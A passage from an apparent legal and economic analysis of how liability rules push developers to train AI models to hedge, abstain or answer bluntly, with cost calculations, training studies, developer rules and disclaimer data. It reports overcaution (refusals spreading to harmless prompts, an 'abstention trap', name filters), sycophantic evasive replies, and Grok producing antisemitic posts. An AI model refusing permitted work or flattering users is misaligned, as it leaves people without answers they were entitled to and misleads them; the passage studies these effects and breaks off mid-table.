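A statement of doubt can be as false as a confident one. Suppose the state has revoked the licence of another imaginary firm, Dunmore Roofing, and the official notice is in the assistant's search results. If the assistant tells the homeowner "It's unclear whether Dunmore is properly licensed", it misrepresents the evidence. The homeowner may then hire Dunmore after a reassuring phone call, which they would have been very unlikely to do if the assistant had reported the revocation.

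Under the FTC's test, the homeowner could argue that the hedge falsely implied that the available evidence was mixed. The argument should be fairly strong if the assistant had the notice in front of it, but weaker if the assistant had found nothing and merely worded its answer badly. Defamation law would not help the homeowner, because an answer that is too favorable to Dunmore does not harm anyone's reputation.

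Hedging a correct answer makes people less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a general hedge lowered accuracy from about 95% to 83%, and a first-person hedge lowered it from 92% to 89%. If homeowners behaved like the trivia players, an accurate warning that began "I'm not sure, maybe" would persuade about four in a hundred of them.

The choice between "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear" may matter legally too. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Those who had seen general hedges ("it's unclear") were more likely than those who had seen first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to blame the AI's own limitations (7.4% against 20.7%). So "It's unclear whether Pellworth has been sued for fraud" may suggest that something in the records points to a fraud suit.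 If the records contain nothing like that, Pellworth could object that the hedge itself implies a defamatory fact. "I haven't searched court records" carries less of that risk, especially if the homeowner had asked about lawsuits.

A few participants read the hedges more cynically. One thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". A reader who assumes every hedge is legal boilerplate has no reason to pay more attention to an important one.

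More detailed displays of uncertainty can cause other problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead. That is reasonable if the account is accurate, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious.

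A hedge written in response to the user's mood can overstate or understate the assistant's uncertainty. A regulator could usefully compare the assistant's wording with the evidence it had, across many answers. If the assistant used "it's unclear" about as often for firms with revoked licences as for firms with no record, homeowners would learn almost nothing from the phrase about the firm they had asked about.

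## What would a developer train a model to do to limit its liability?

A developer that cared only about legal costs would train its assistant to answer plainly when it is very likely to be right, hedge when it is fairly likely, and otherwise decline. The liability rule affects the cut-offs. Under most rules, declining adds very little to the developer's legal costs, even when the homeowner badly needed the answer.

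### A cost calculation for one judgment

Let *p* be the probability that the facts implied by a judgment are true, *V* the value to the developer of a correct answer, and *H* the average legal cost of a wrong answer, counting the many that nobody sues over. An unhedged answer is then worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average, and abstaining is worth zero. If these are the only options, the developer does better on average by answering when *p* is above *H*/(*V* + *H*).

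These numbers are illustrative. For a flat "I'd avoid them", let *V* be 1 and *H* be 4. A hedged version, with a note on how little evidence there is, helps the homeowner less but is less risky, so let its *V* be 0.7 and its *H* be 2.

| Probability of being right | Flat answer | Hedged answer | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0 | Hedge |
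| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0 | Answer flatly |

The hedged answer is worth 2.7*p* − 2, so it is better than declining once *p* passes about 0.74. The flat answer is worth 5*p* − 4 and becomes better than the hedged one at about 0.87. If the legal costs fall to 1 for a flat answer and 0.5 for a hedged one, the cut-offs drop to about 0.42 and 0.63. An assistant with a 70% chance of being right about Pellworth would decline under the first set of costs and answer flatly under the second.

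A hedge is worth using only if it reduces the legal cost by a larger percentage than it reduces the value. In this example, it halves the cost and reduces the value by 30%. If it lowered the cost only from 4 to 3, a 25% reduction, the developer would never hedge.

Experiments suggest that this condition is hard to meet through readers' caution alone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the wrong answers cut people's acceptance of those answers from 59% to 34%. When the system chose which answers to hedge, people accepted 49% of the correct answers it hedged, compared with 87% without hedges, although the differences in that part of the experiment were not statistically significant. Both are relative falls of a little over 40%, so if hedging reduced legal costs only by making fewer people believe the answer, the developer would gain almost nothing. The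 legal advantage has to come mainly from courts treating a specific hedge as a narrower claim.

Praise is much safer for the developer than criticism. If the assistant wrongly recommends Dunmore Roofing, the firm with the revoked licence, the homeowner may have a complaint but Dunmore has none. Suppose that lowers *H* from 4 to 0.5. A flat recommendation is then worth giving once *p* passes one third, while a flat warning is worth giving only once *p* passes 0.8. Henderson and colleagues expect a similar effect from broad defamation liability, which could encourage systems that say only positive things about people or don't discuss them at all. Such a system could conceal true information about a sexual predator.

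### How legal costs get into training

A developer can build legal concerns into the scores it gives answers during training, the examples it trains on, or the rules it applies afterwards, without entering *H* as a sum of money.

The most direct method is to penalise wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. This is the flat-answer calculation with *V* set to 1 and *H* to λ. On logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty was wrong about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, its errors fell below 2%, and it declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering. On competition mathematics, a larger model's wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as the penalty rose from 0 to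 10, but at 10 it declined about a third of the problems.

Other projects use milder settings. *TruthRL* (2025) sets the penalty at 1, which implies that the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above one half. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer invented answers. A developer worried about lawsuits could adjust either the penalty or the reward.

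Grading rubrics also set a cut-off for answering, but less visibly. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rubric that scores honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a confident correct answer gets 5, answering confidently instead of abstaining gains two points when right and loses two when wrong, so the cut-off is again a one-half chance of being right. A developer could raise it to about two thirds by giving "I don't know" a 3.67, without mentioning liability.

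Preference data often discourage hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A legal department that wants more hedges therefore has to counteract reward models that score hedged answers lower. Standard tests have a similar bias, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers.

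Some developers will also want to discourage hedging, because a model can learn to hedge everything to protect its score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, limits the number of uncertain phrases based on the caption's length. Each phrase over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%.

A deployer can write an instruction instead of training the model. "Criticise a contractor only if you are at least 80% sure" would follow the calculation closely, but it may not work. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were still wrong more than 10% of the time. "Never comment on a named firm" is probably easier for a model to follow, which gives a marketplace worried about liability a reason to choose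 the cruder rule.

The crudest rule is a filter outside the model. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* describes how, in late 2024, ChatGPT ended any conversation in which the user typed certain names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. In a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023 and connects it with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that ChatGPT defamed him. Willison (2024) notes that the filter affected only the consumer apps, not the version that other companies build on. A filter like this applies at every value of *p*, so it also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a thank-you note to a roofer named David Mayer.

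### Why a coarse penalty spreads

Training adjusts millions of numbers that a model uses to answer many different questions, so training it on one question changes its answers to others. Lawyers may be worried only about the model making up fraud lawsuits, but the training may also make it reluctant to say whether a dehumidifier is noisy.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for safety refusals in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but the training also raised the refusal rate above 20% for harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, its tendency to refuse another rises roughly in proportion to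 how similarly the model represents them. If Pellworth's lawyers complain and the developer trains the assistant to refuse "Is Pellworth dishonest?", it could easily start refusing "Does Pellworth offer a warranty?"

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes taking the harmless parts of the refused prompts and training the model to answer ordinary questions that contain them. For Pellworth, the developer would pair the refusal with useful answers about the firm's warranty, opening hours and licence. General-purpose examples worked much less well, so a developer can't rely on a large stock of ordinary conversations to keep refusals from spreading to harmless questions.

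A penalty for wrong answers can make a model answer even easy questions less often. Suppose half of the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. At *H* = 4, answering an easy question gains 0.75 on average and answering a hard one loses 3, so a model that always answers loses about 1.13 per question. Declining only the hard questions would be best, but answering less often across the board also improves the average and is simpler to learn.

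*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model trained on trivia stopped answering questions it could answer well. The researchers held out 500 such questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer one of them fell from practically 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and changed nothing else, abstention didn't spread to the questions the model could answer well.

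The model then gets stuck abstaining. If *a* is its probability of answering, the correction it receives is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. Developers usually add a pull towards the original model to prevent drastic changes, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. The average reward still climbs towards zero, so training appears to be going well. *KARL* (2026) calls a similar collapse an "abstention trap".

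The experiment was somewhat artificial. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which a model that always answered would lose points, and they made the model decide with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Ordinary refusals may behave differently, and a larger model recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though the researchers ran it only once. But the warning still applies to any developer that uses one penalty for both risky accusations and everyday advice.

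Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and rewarding it separately for correct answers and for accurate confidence. The company applies a confidence cut-off only when it deploys the system. This would suit a developer that wants to limit its liability very well, because it could require a confidence of 0.9 for an accusation of fraud and 0.4 for a claim about a dehumidifier, and change either number after a court ruling without retraining the model.

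### Which liability rules reward calibrated answers?

An answer is calibrated when its confidence matches its chance of being right. The table applies the calculation to five rules, again with invented costs. Unless a row lists different values, a correct flat answer is worth 1 and a correct hedged answer is worth 0.7.

| Rule | Assumed costs | Hedge above | Answer flatly above | Behaviour it mainly rewards |
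|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for any falsehood | 4 flat, 2 hedged | 0.74 | 0.87 | Silence when in doubt |
| Negligence, for a careful company | 1 flat, 0.5 hedged | 0.42 | 0.63 | Whatever courts accept as care |
| Protection for disclosed-basis opinions | 4 flat; 0.5 with the evidence stated, which keeps a value of 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.97 | Giving the evidence |
| Liability after notice: before a complaint | None | Never | 0 | Blunt answers |
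| Liability after notice: after a complaint | 20 flat, 10 hedged | 0.93 | 0.97 | Blocking the topic |
| Liability for undisclosed steering, added to liability for any falsehood | 4 flat, 2 hedged, 0.5 for a concealed refusal | 0.56 | 0.87 | Open refusals |

*Liability for any falsehood* gives the developer a strong reason to improve accuracy, but training the model to stay silent often costs less. The developer also receives only part of the benefit of a true warning. Suppose a correct answer about Pellworth has a total benefit of 5 and a wrong one does 4 of harm. People would be better off with the answer whenever *p*, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.44. But a developer that earns 1 from a correct answer and pays for all the harm from a wrong one would have the model answer only when *p* is above 0.8.

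Bar-Gill and Hamdani (2002), in *Optimal Liability for Libel*, studied a related problem for publishers, who decide both whether to check a story and whether to run it. They showed that no single measure of damages, including damages equal to the harm, leads to the best choice on both. When checking works reasonably well, they would set damages equal to the social benefit of publishing the truth. That is a reasonable starting point for an assistant that can easily search court records, though a court would struggle to put a dollar value on a true warning about a roofer.

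Strict rules may also make people trust a model's statements more, a benefit that the table leaves out. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, describe a "warming effect", in which people believe a statement more because the speaker could be sued if it were false. If liability made homeowners trust the assistant's warnings, *V* would rise along with *H*. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* finds that very lax rules fail to deter baseless accusations and very strict ones deter true criticism, so a moderate rule is often best. How well a moderate rule works depends heavily on whether courts can recognise a weak claim.

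*Negligence* is such a moderate rule, and it rewards calibration if courts define care as checking records and measuring errors. But Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might spend their money on boilerplate warnings and then argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the answer. Then *H* falls while *p* stays the same, and homeowners get more false accusations. Henderson and colleagues favour a safe harbour for companies that follow agreed technical practices. This would avoid much of the problem, provided that a warning label alone didn't qualify.

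Rules that depend on what the company knew have a different weakness. Henderson and colleagues point out that developers might avoid inquiring into what their models say or why. Confidence reports would make this worse. If the assistant reported 30% confidence in the four lawsuits and the company showed the accusation anyway, Pellworth's lawyers would want that record. Without further protection, a cautious company might choose not to create it.

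Of the rules compared here, *protection for disclosed-basis opinions* encourages calibrated answers the most. The developer would give the evidence at almost any probability above 0.36, and the homeowner could judge how good it was. The developer's liability stays low only if the evidence is real, so this rule also rewards finding sources and quoting them accurately.

Under *liability only after notice*, the assistant is free to answer, but the developer has no legal reason to check anything until someone complains. After a complaint, the developer has to be almost certain of the claim before it lets the assistant repeat it, which strengthens the incentive to block disputed criticism.

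*Liability for undisclosed steering*, the FTC's proposed theory, covers hidden objectives but not honest mistakes. Avoiding lawsuits is an objective that users didn't ask for, so secretly training an assistant to give vague answers about any firm that might sue would look a lot like steering. A prominent notice such as "We don't comment on individual firms" would probably avoid this problem. A developer could therefore still choose silence, but it would face more legal risk if its model pretended to answer.

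### What silence costs

A developer whose model refuses too much loses customers. If each refusal costs the developer 0.5 in lost business, the cut-off for hedging under the first rule falls from 0.74 to 0.56, just as it does when a concealed refusal carries a legal cost. For a general-purpose assistant with several close competitors, lost business may well matter more than any lawsuit.

Commercial pressure, though, favours pleasing answers, which aren't always calibrated. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that users rate flattering models as better and trust them more. The state lawsuits over flattery have now made that behaviour a legal risk too. A developer might try to avoid both problems by training its assistant to take no side.

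Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this idea by training a model to prefer neutral responses. When users said they intended to do something harmful, the model explicitly approved or disapproved only 0.6% of the time, but it often accepted their framing and validated their feelings. It told one user who wrote about having cheated on a girlfriend, "Your feelings are valid", and didn't address the cheating. An evasive reply like this can suggest approval in a way that an open refusal doesn't. If the homeowner asks about Dunmore and gets three friendly paragraphs on how to choose a roofer, they may reasonably assume that nothing is wrong with the firm.

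The law mostly doesn't penalize developers for withholding useful advice. Imagine 1,000 questions about contractors on which a warning has a 70% chance of being right. Flat warnings would be correct 700 times and wrong 300 times, and at the higher legal costs the developer would lose 500 overall. It therefore trains the model to decline all 1,000. This protects 300 firms from false warnings, but 700 homeowners miss accurate ones. Those homeowners generally have no claim, because an open refusal doesn't deceive anyone, and most of them will never know what they missed.

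### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the developer knows *p* and can make the assistant's wording reflect it, but current wording reflects it only loosely. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging gave some information about accuracy, but not nearly enough to support a cut-off at 0.87.

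True statements can also cost the developer money, because a firm that really has been sued for fraud may still threaten legal action, and the developer has to pay to respond even if it wins. If each correct accusation costs 0.2, the cut-off for a flat answer, ignoring hedges, rises from 0.80 to 0.83. A $10 million judgment might bankrupt a small developer, while a large one can treat it as a business expense, so the small developer will be more cautious than its average legal cost suggests.

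Many of the people who train these systems also want them to be truthful, and would spend money on accuracy even if no one could sue.

The hardest part to define is *p*, the chance that an implied fact is true, because readers may disagree about what a judgment implies. One homeowner may take "I'd avoid them" to mean that customers have complained, while another takes it as a guess. When the assistant ranks presidents by an openly stated set of values, the ranking may imply no fact at all. In that case, defamation and deception law give the developer little reason to stop the assistant from answering, and a developer that does so is more likely to be avoiding bad publicity or another letter from an attorney general.

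## What have developers in fact trained models to say?

Developers have mostly trained their assistants to respond rather than stay silent, although fear of lawsuits alone might have favored silence. In their published rules, developers tell models to engage with contested questions and admit doubt, and stock medical disclaimers almost disappeared between 2022 and 2025. When a particular person complained, developers usually responded with a narrow fix, such as blocking a name or withdrawing a product. Outsiders know much less about why developers made these choices, because companies publish rules and test results but not the training records behind them.

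### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. When OpenAI released the first version in May 2024, it planned to use the document as guidance for the researchers and trainers who do preference training. A rule in the Model Spec can therefore affect what a model learns, though nobody outside OpenAI can see how strongly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) treats opinions differently depending on the subject. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the assistant should generally set out the considerations "without taking a stance", but it should say plainly that genocide is wrong. If a user asks whether it prefers the current president or the last one, the recommended answer is that it has no personal political beliefs but is happy to discuss both. Users can still ask for a one-sided argument, and a deployer can instruct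 the model to oppose affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about the deployer's instruction.

When someone does want an opinion, the assistant should frame it as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty". This distinction is sensible because a preference for punctual roofers over cheap ones isn't a guess that could turn out wrong. But calling "I'd avoid them" subjective doesn't tell the homeowner whether the assistant knows anything about Pellworth, which is mostly what matters under the law on implied facts.

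OpenAI says that if a user presses its assistant to pick a side, the assistant should remind them that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. This looks like an attempt to keep the answer from being attributed to OpenAI, but the company gives no legal reason for it. In its own example of a good answer, the assistant flips an imaginary coin, lands on "yes", and leaves out the reminder.

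OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". On medical, legal and financial matters, it says the assistant should give information rather than definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation even on these topics. In its example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The approved answer gives no verdict, but mentions that index funds suit most people better and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. Deployers can switch this rule off.

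OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The invented payoffs in the earlier calculation follow the same order, but so would those of a developer who cared only about the homeowner. The ranking also doesn't set how sure an assistant must be before it answers, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. An assistant could follow the ranking by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong, or by waiting until it is 80% sure.

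The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists three goals, one of which is to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm". It also gives damaging false information about a person as an example of an error a model might make. The remedies it suggests include avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty, but not keeping quiet about people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that legal staff are among the many employees who comment on the rules, but also that the statement of goals is not a direct instruction to the model. Readers can only infer which rules, if any, the legal staff changed.

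OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update added guidance on questions with false premises and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary of that update mentions no change to the rules on opinions.

### Anthropic's and xAI's rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the company as "ultimately responsible for Claude". The phrase explains why Claude should trust Anthropic more than it trusts deployers or users. It isn't an admission that Claude's statements are Anthropic's, though a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it. Deployers accept responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms.

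Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer opinions on hot-button political issues. If asked, Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's recommended answer about the two presidents denies having political beliefs. The difference could matter under deception law because "I have no political beliefs," unlike "I'd rather not say," makes a claim about what the model would otherwise answer. A tester might cast doubt on that claim by getting the same ranking of presidents a hundred times in a row.

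By November 2025, Anthropic had added a similar rule to Claude's system prompt. Fortune reported that month that the company had newly instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic was defending itself at the time against what its chief executive called "inaccurate claims".

A company's worry that customers will rely on what a model says can lead the model to decline to answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells Claude never to discuss current weather conditions. Anthropic expects Claude to obey and to tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the topic. Claude is meant to assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays. The airline's caution is understandable after Air Canada's experience with its chatbot, and the customer at least learns that they need to look elsewhere.

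xAI has pushed its chatbot Grok towards bolder opinions. In July 2025, Fortune reported that new instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They also told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. PolitiFact connects the change with Elon Musk's complaint that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Grok was posting antisemitic messages within days. In an explanation that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed three lines in the instructions, including one telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases in order to engage the user.

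When a user asked Grok 4, a newer model, "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Willison quotes xAI's account of this behaviour and the fix, an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own "independent" analysis. Before the fix, xAI would have struggled to argue that such an answer had nothing to do with the company's views, though nobody there seems to have intended the behaviour.

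Published instructions can also be incomplete. xAI said one of the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts was that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison points out that this line is missing from the system prompt history xAI had published. A regulator looking for hidden steering would need the instructions that were actually in use and their dates.

### How closely do models follow the rules?

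*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, using other language models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on some important ones, including those on regulated advice and political manipulation. OpenAI's models were comparatively good at avoiding judgmental refusals. A legal department would choose the opposite pattern, because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, while a judgmental refusal is only embarrassing.

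OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of their abilities. In March 2026 it began publishing its own tests of how well they follow it, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI thinks the results show a real improvement from one generation of models to the next, slightly exaggerated because it judged older models by newer rules.

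### The disappearing medical disclaimer

The best evidence about what models say, as opposed to what developers want them to say, concerns medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches. They asked each question three times between February and April 2025, and counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

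| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer | Highest single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% |

The fall is large, but its year-by-year course is less certain. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2022, so the starting figure reflects one product. One Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of the 2024 average. If the nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged a little over 1%, so disclaimers had nearly vanished outside Google a year earlier than the table suggests.

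Sharma and colleagues also tested models on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The overall rate still fell, but Google's model was clearly an exception.

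The researchers didn't count "You should see a doctor" as a disclaimer, but OpenAI's rule accepts that advice in place of a statement that the assistant isn't a professional, so a model could follow the rule perfectly and still score zero, which was GPT-4.5's score. The researchers also tested the versions of the models that other companies build on. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI relies partly on a permanent notice asking users to check important facts. Some disclaimers may therefore have moved from the model's answers to that notice, where they probably do less good.

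The disclaimers were rare where the danger was greatest. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions. Across all the models, the rate for medication was 2.5%. A lawyer deciding where to put warnings would surely have started with drug interactions, which can kill quickly and have well-documented answers. The pattern looks more like a learned tendency to add disclaimers on emotional subjects than a plan to limit liability.

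### Tests of political even-handedness

In October 2025, OpenAI reported a test of about 500 questions on 100 political topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to highly charged. OpenAI counted five things as bias: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's views, dismissing them, and refusing without good reason. An assistant that gave Missouri's ranking of presidents as its own opinion would lose points, and so would one that declined to discuss the matter. OpenAI wanted the assistant to lay out the competing arguments.

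GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models on this test. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most of those answers aren't about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

In November 2025 Anthropic published its own test, which used 1,350 pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as arguing for the Republican or the Democratic approach to health care. A model did well if it helped equally with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%. A model could score well by misleading both sides equally,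 because the test compares the answers with each other and not with the facts.

Both companies had another model do the grading, which creates a further problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A developer that used such a grader in training could teach its model to be politely evasive.

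Political pressure may explain why the companies measured and advertised even-handedness when they did. Missouri's letters and the White House order on AI purchases both date from July 2025, and a company that wants federal contracts has a good commercial reason to prove its neutrality. But that pressure can't have been the origin of OpenAI's rule, because OpenAI had already instructed its models to "assume an objective point of view" in its first Model Spec, in May 2024. Neither test covered judgments about private firms like Pellworth.

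### Refusing and guessing

OpenAI has been moving away from flat refusals on dangerous subjects. Since September 2025, its Model Spec has instructed models to give whatever part of an answer is safe, an approach the company calls safe completion.

The industry's own tests discourage models from saying "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model trained to score well should always guess.

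OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If only right answers count, o4-mini looks slightly better than its successor, even though it was wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and its successor −4.

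These numbers show that a developer can greatly increase abstention when it wants to, but not that lawsuits were the reason. OpenAI presented the change as progress against hallucination, and the questions were trivia that nobody was likely to sue over. More abstention on one test also doesn't mean more abstention everywhere. When Mohamadi and colleagues threatened leading models with heavy penalties, the models still almost never declined to answer.

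### What changed after legal complaints

Legal risk is a much more convincing explanation when a change closely followed a complaint. Google withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website after Senator Blackburn accused the model of defaming her. The company said it had never meant the public to use Gemma for factual questions, and kept it available to software developers. The withdrawal reduced the number of people likely to see a false accusation, but did not make the model less likely to produce one.

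ChatGPT's filter on certain names had a similar logic. One of the names was Jonathan Turley, who had publicly objected to a false accusation. A filter is attractive to a company facing an angry letter because an engineer can add a name in minutes and be sure that it works. Retraining might take weeks, and the model might still repeat the claim in other words.

Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta is the only one of these known to have given the complainant a role in later work on the model. The settlement made him an adviser on political bias, which is an odd match for his complaint about a checkable falsehood. Meta said it had made great progress on both accuracy and bias but gave no figures. Llama 4's low score on Anthropic's test doesn't show whether his advice has helped, because Meta released that model four months before the settlement.

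OpenAI's usage policies, reissued on October 29, 2025, forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. After they were reissued, people claimed online that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on health, replied that the term was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The episode shows that a company can limit its legal exposure through its terms while its assistant keeps answering, so the wording of those terms is a poor basis for inferring legal motives behind a model's behaviour.

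### Did lawsuits make models more cautious?

Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, the FTC opened its first inquiry into the company that year, and Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024. Medical disclaimers nearly disappeared over the same period, which suggests that developers do not simply respond to legal risk by adding warnings.

But the evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI came more than a year after Sharma and colleagues finished collecting answers, so their study doesn't cover the sharpest rise in legal risk. A well-advised developer might also have dropped the disclaimers because it was thinking about liability. A stock disclaimer does little to cure a misleading claim under consumer-protection law, and it annoys customers. If the developer's lawyers had concluded that a permanent notice on the screen gave almost as much protection,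 they would have seen little added legal risk in removing the disclaimer.

User preference is better documented, at least for ChatGPT. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, it announced fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and said the update reflected user feedback. Three months earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI and other companies about harmful chatbot answers. OpenAI didn't say which caveats it had removed, and a company would be unlikely to announce that it had added some on its lawyers' advice. Still, OpenAI advertised fewer caveats while regulators were asking for more safeguards.

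Competition for users is hard to separate from user preference, because users who dislike an assistant's warnings can switch to another. OpenAI relies on this in the Model Spec, trusting that deployers who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition on test scores is different because it rewards a confident guess even if no user wants one.

The explanation most flattering to developers is that models give fewer disclaimers because they have become more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurately a model read medical images, the fewer disclaimers it gave (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were generally more accurate, so anything else that changed over the same years would produce a similar correlation. Accuracy also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, almost never gave a disclaimer about medication.

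The medical disclaimers may also have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove them. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to correct answers that began with a hedge. If a developer's reward model has the same bias, each round of training will remove a few more warnings. Blunt answers about Pellworth could spread in the same way.

On current evidence, fear of particular complainants explains the filters and withdrawals fairly well, and user preference is the best-supported reason for cutting caveats in 2026. The earlier fall in disclaimers remains unexplained, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't tie it to any design change.

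### Records that would separate the causes

The companies probably hold most of the missing evidence already.

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
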